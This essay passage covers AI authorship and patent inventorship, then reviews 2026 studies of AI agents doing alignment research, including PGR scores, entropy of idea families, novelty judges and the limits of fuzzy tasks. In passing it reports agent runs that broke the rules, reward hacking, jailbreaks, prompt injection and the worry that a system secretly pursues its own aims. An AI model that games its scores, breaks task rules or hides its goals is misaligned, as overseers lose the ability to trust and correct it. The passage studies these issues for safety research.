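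Authors must disclose what the AI did and take responsibility for it themselves. Many journals also publish a list of who did what, using a standard set of fourteen roles that includes conceptualisation, software and formal analysis. The scheme was designed for people, but an editor could easily add a column for AI. Readers could then see what the AI and each person contributed, without any claim about who deserves credit.

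### Do these exclusions depend on consciousness?

The Federal Circuit said that it did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters", because the wording of the statute decided the case. It noted that inventors have to swear to their beliefs, and declined to decide whether an AI system can form beliefs. Thaler has described DABUS as sentient, but proving this would not change the result, because DABUS would still not be a human being.

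Courts do not examine an inventor's experience, even though the word "mind" in patent law's definition of conception seems to refer to consciousness. They look for notebooks, letters or witnesses to corroborate her account and establish whether she had a complete idea by a certain date. A judge could check an AI agent's log for the same thing. The law prevents this because the agent is not a person, but legislators could change that rule without learning anything new about machine experience.

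The journals' rule is harder to classify. A philosopher who thinks that only a conscious being can be responsible for anything would say that accountability requires consciousness. But consciousness is not enough to make a being accountable. In 1975 the physicist Jack Hetherington listed his Siamese cat as co-author of a paper in *Physical Review Letters*, under the name F. D. C. Willard, because he had written the paper as "we" and did not want to retype it. Most people believe that cats are conscious, but a cat cannot explain an error in the data.

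Editors mostly need an author who replies to questions, corrects mistakes, and has a reputation or a job to lose. An AI agent could do the first two, at least until its developer withdrew it. A company can accept legal liability even though nobody supposes it has feelings, so a developer might one day offer to take responsibility for its agent's papers. Editors would then have to decide whether a company's promise is as good as a scientist's, but they wouldn't need a theory of consciousness to do so.

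## Can novelty be measured in automated alignment research?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, for example by stopping a model from lying under pressure or from agreeing with whatever a user already believes. The field has more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so AI companies have begun to give some of this work to research agents.

It matters whether those agents have their own ideas or only tune known methods. Agents that only tune can speed up work on problems people already know how to approach, but they may not help with problems that nobody has a good method for. If they all tune the same method, one flaw in it could spoil all their results. Two 2026 Anthropic studies examined the agents' ideas as well as their scores. In both, some runs broke the rules, and the researchers excluded those runs from the reported results.

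### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem about supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, and nobody can run that experiment yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced a substitute in which a small model plays the part of the people:

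1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

The student can end up better than its teacher if the teacher's labels bring out abilities that the larger model already has. Burns and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines as

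PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

The main task in Wen's study was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student, a larger model, would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

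Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the invented example, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 would mean it is right 79.4% of the time. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

This task is outcome-gradable, meaning that software can score each attempt, in this case on test data whose labels the agents could not see. The result shows that agents can make fast progress on such a task. It is weaker evidence about inventiveness, because the two researchers were adjusting methods from earlier papers while the agents could propose anything. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which favours whoever submits the most.

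Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive and simple, and a few as "alien". One "alien" idea, which reached a PGR of 0.75, scores each training example by how well the teacher's label fits the way the larger model groups similar examples internally, then discards the lower-scoring half. It uses standard techniques, such as checking whether an example's nearest neighbours have the same label, so any novelty must lie in how it combines them. The word "alien" reflects the researchers' own surprise, which is some evidence of novelty because they know the field well, but a search for the closest earlier method would be better evidence.

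### Measuring how widely the agents search

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends a group-level measure, such as entropy, to check whether nine agents are all doing the same thing. Rating one idea at a time cannot show this.

Wen and colleagues had Claude assign each idea to one of eleven families, including self-training, distillation, data filtering and "other". At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices. If a share p of the agents is working in a family, then

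entropy = sum over families of p × log₂(1/p).

Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), the same quantity that measures how surprising a single hint is. Suppose three of the nine agents are working on self-training, two on distillation, two on ensembles, one on data filtering and one on loss functions. Self-training contributes (3/9) × log₂(9/3) = 0.53 bits. The two families with two agents each contribute 0.96 bits together, and the two with one agent each contribute 0.70, so the entropy is about 2.2 bits. The table compares this with other ways the agents could divide. Its last column is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

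| How the nine agents divide | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Nine different families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Groups of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 | 2.20 | 4.6 |
| Eight in one family, one in another | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared two teams of nine agents. The researchers gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. That team kept trying varied approaches and reached the higher PGR. The other team, which had no assigned directions, soon concentrated on a few families of methods such as self-training, though its PGR was still almost triple the human baseline. People wrote the starting directions, so they deserve some credit for the variety and perhaps for the extra progress. But with only one team of each kind, part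 of the difference could be luck.

Entropy also doesn't measure novelty. Nine agents would score 3.17 bits if each repeated a different textbook method, and zero if they jointly developed a new kind of method. Splitting self-training into two families could also raise the score without any change in what the agents do. Entropy is most useful alongside a comparison with earlier work.

### A method that did not transfer

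A method that works only on the data where an agent found it is closer to tuning than to a general idea. Wen's team therefore tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

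The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had earlier scored 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97. The agents' best method may therefore never have been tested this way, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested method as the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the production model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one simple way of doing it.

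The failed trial shows that a PGR of 0.97 on two small models is poor evidence of what a method will do elsewhere, but one failure does not mean that the agents' methods are useless at scale. The trial could not show whether the method is new.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader study in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour for which tests already existed, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and read one another's results.

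The score works like the PGR. On each test, a method's score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closes 64%, 50% and 20% of the gaps on three tests scores 40%, but a method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

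The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. They also helped on larger models and on tests the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each, and Chen's team carried the ideas out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs around 150 times. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best methods from the agents' runs closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human idea, but the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human idea. Chen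 and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

They also tested whether human direction helps. Thirty new runs that each started from one researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that started with no human idea. Chen and colleagues point out that every run began with a survey of the published literature, which people wrote, so the result does not mean that the agents no longer need people's ideas. It shows that one researcher's choice of direction added little to what the literature had already provided. In a separate trial on sycophancy, a team with a literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap and a team without one closed 20.7%, but each condition had only one run, so the comparison is only suggestive.

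For most failures, the agents settled on one family of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one of two answers, which is also standard. For jailbreaks, the researchers tried to prevent this by giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. They measured how evenly the methods were spread across families using entropy, which would be 3 bits for eight equally popular families. At first, those teams had an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams whose members shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all the teams were near 0.4 bits.

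This differs from April's result, where different starting points kept the agents apart. Both findings may be right, since the tasks, the lists of families and the kinds of direction were all different. The August result is better supported because it comes from seven runs for each type of team.

Grouping methods into broad families can hide differences between them, as the work on deception shows. A small model may correctly say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then change its answer when a user offers a $200 tip to hear something else. The best human idea and the best agent method both used a published technique, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The human proposal focused on the questions where the model gave way. The agent's method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true. The model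 had to learn to check the statement, because contradicting it every time would fail on half the examples. An entropy score treats the two methods as the same, although each adds something to the shared technique.

Agents from other companies mostly combine known techniques too. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 engineering tasks in AI development and examined each model's best of three attempts at each task, 252 solutions in all. A language model sorted the solutions, and the team checked by hand those it labelled novel. They confirmed only three as novel, while 111 (44%) combined established techniques. The hand check could not find novel solutions that the language model had missed, so the true number may be somewhat higher. None of the three came from Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the best average score.

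### Asking agents for surprising ideas

Chen's team also built a novelty judge that searches the web, names the papers it compares an idea with, and looks for earlier work that would count against a high score. It rates only the core training mechanism and ignores complexity, standard components and whether the method works. It gives each idea two scores from 1 to 100, because an idea can be unlike anything published and still be obvious to try.

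| Score | Dissimilarity from earlier work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | A published technique, essentially unchanged | The field's default method |
| 21–40 | A known method with minor changes | An obvious combination of standard techniques |
| 41–60 | Includes a part or combination found in no single earlier method | A sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious |
| 61–80 | Most parts have no close published counterpart | Something most researchers would not think to try |
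| 81–100 | No close relative in the literature | A mechanism that a literature search does not turn up |

Three Claude models rated each idea twice, and an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gives the averages. The 30 human ideas scored 45 for dissimilarity and 42 for surprise, while a matching sample of the agents' ideas scored 37 and 33. The agents' seven winning methods scored 42 and 36. The agents got better results with ideas that were, if anything, slightly less novel. If the judges favoured ideas written by models, that bias would have narrowed the human lead, so it can't explain the lead.

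The team then repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but this time an agent could train a model only after the judge had rated its idea above 60 for surprise. The table compares the best methods with and without this filter.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Dissimilarity | 47 | 57 | 47 | 69 |
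| Safety gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

Human ideas for the same two failures scored 36 and 41 for surprise. The rise in surprise is partly automatic, since the filtered search excluded ideas that scored 60 or less. Dissimilarity also rose, and it is better evidence because the filter did not use it.

Even so, the agents could resubmit ideas without limit, and language models are inconsistent judges of novelty. If a judge wrongly passed an ordinary idea 5% of the time, an agent that submitted 20 ordinary ideas would get at least one through about 64% of the time. An independent panel of experts could provide a useful check by searching for the source of each winning method.

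The filtered search matched or beat the ordinary one on the tests the agents were optimising, but a behavioural audit gave mixed results. The audit used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and then questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour. The surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was less safe and only just better than no training, even though it had closed more of the gap on the tests.

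Each of these results comes from a single run. When Chen and colleagues repeated other sycophancy runs, the results varied by more than the 6 to 12 points they were trying to detect, so a rise from 23% to 34% could be chance. The experiment does show that people can ask agents for less obvious ideas and get them, at least by the judge's standard, without losing performance on the tests, but it doesn't show that those ideas are better.

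### When nobody can mark the answer

A chemist can test her agent's catalyst in a reactor and measure the yield. The two Anthropic studies also had a measurable outcome, and the April team chose its problem partly for that reason. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of alignment research lacks such an outcome.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, whereas a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks one, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nearly everyone can tell whether there is a bus in a photograph, for example, though few could define exactly what a bus looks like. The difficult tasks are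 those where people make systematic errors of judgement, as when most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

Physicists corrected that mistake through experiments, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance. Their most important question is whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. They can't safely release a powerful system to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how far that evidence applies.

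Combining the evidence is another hard judgement. Suppose the initial chance that a system has hidden aims is one half, and ten studies each give a result that is twice as likely if it has none. If the studies are independent, the odds in the system's favour become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of hidden aims falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single study, which would leave the chance at about 33%. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if each study is accurate on its own.

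Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse for agents than for people. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Developers also train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents produce a lot of work for reviewers to check, and may make some mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to look for. These reasons are plausible, but they are mostly based on how developers build models, not on a measured comparison of errors in human and AI research.

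If nearly all the methods for addressing a failure come from one family, a weakness in that family affects them all, and a hundred successes count for much less than they seem to. Low entropy is an early sign of this risk, so measuring it is useful for more than counting ideas. But it reflects only the similarities that the list of families records, and two methods from different families can still depend on the same unstated assumption about how models work.

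Novelty also makes supervision harder, because the less an idea resembles earlier work, the fewer reviewers have the experience to find its faults. Anthropic similarly warns that the models' ideas could become hard to verify and lead to an "alien science". Filtering for surprising ideas would push agents in that direction, so the extra novelty could bring more undetected errors.

### Which measures still work

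The objections from Bowkis and colleagues mostly concern the value of results, not their novelty. Someone can compare an idea with the nearest earlier paper without knowing whether the idea works. The table sorts the measures from these studies by whether they need an automatic score.

| Measure | Needs an automatic score? | What remains on a hard-to-supervise task |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered, or safety gap closed | Yes | Nothing to calculate |
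| Closest match in earlier work | No | Novelty, with no information about soundness |
| Surprise rating | No | An opinion, which depends on what the judge knows |
| Entropy of method families | No | The spread of approaches, if the list of families fits the problem |
| Runs with and without human ideas | Yes, to compare performance | Whether the two groups propose different ideas |
| Speed, reliability and recovery from setbacks (Li and colleagues) | Yes, mostly | Whether the agent's code runs |
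| Record of prompts, papers and instructions | No | Who and what supplied each idea |

Li and colleagues calculate their measures of speed and recovery from recorded results, without using a language model as a judge. They check how soon an agent finds a strong solution, how often its changes run correctly, and whether it recovers after a change that makes its results worse. This makes the measures easy to repeat, but recovery can't be measured without a scorer to determine whether a change made the results worse.

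Wen's team and Anthropic suggest that agents may not need research taste, the ability to guess which ideas will work, because they can easily try a great many. This works only if the good ideas can be identified afterwards. Where no automatic score exists, people have to choose among hundreds of proposals, which requires the research taste that was supposed to be unnecessary.

Bowkis and colleagues propose some ways to test agents on tasks of this kind. One is to give an agent the notes and code from a finished research project, published after the agent's training data ended, and see how well it continues the work compared with people. Another is to use questions that experts can answer but the agent's supervisors cannot. Both give the evaluator a known answer to compare with. Finished projects are a flawed test of novelty, though, because an agent that repeats the original team's path will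 look better than one that finds a different good path. Experts would need to assess the departures separately, and they may disagree on hard questions.

### Can better tests widen what software can score?

Supporters of automation can answer that fuzzy tasks can become crisp. Researchers once noticed sycophancy and deception by reading conversations, and both now have public benchmarks that agents can optimise against. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main difficulty in alignment research. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into an automatic test for it.

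One of their own experiments is the best evidence for this reply. They had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and score each attempt with a Petri audit instead of a fixed benchmark. In about 60 hours the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The experiment turned an open-ended question about how a model behaves in conversation into something an agent could optimise. But the agent was optimising the same kind of audit that produced the final score, which covered only ten failures, while the released model's training had to serve many other purposes.

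Other results from the August study show how easily benchmark scores can mislead. When the agents working on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take over a model, were improving scores on only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method scored 2.0% and −11.9% on two related benchmarks, so on one of them it made the model worse. Scores on several benchmarks together were a better guide, but they still didn't reliably show which method was safer. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the Petri audit as the winner, with harm scores of 5.4 and 5.7 (lower is safer). The agents' later gains on the benchmarks therefore seem to have brought no visible improvement in the behaviour that the benchmarks were supposed to represent.

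Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to evaluate fuzzier work themselves. Bowkis and colleagues raise the strong objection that checking whether this training had worked on a fuzzy task would require someone who can judge performance on that task, which is the ability that is missing. They also warn that once agents design the tests, a flaw in one test will carry over into all the research that optimises against it.

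Designing tests is itself research, so the same questions of novelty and value apply. If an agent proposed a new honesty test, an evaluator could look for the closest existing test and say what the new one adds. She could measure part of its value by counting the failures that older tests missed and that people agree are failures after reading the transcripts. Her count would leave out failures that people do not recognise even after reading them.
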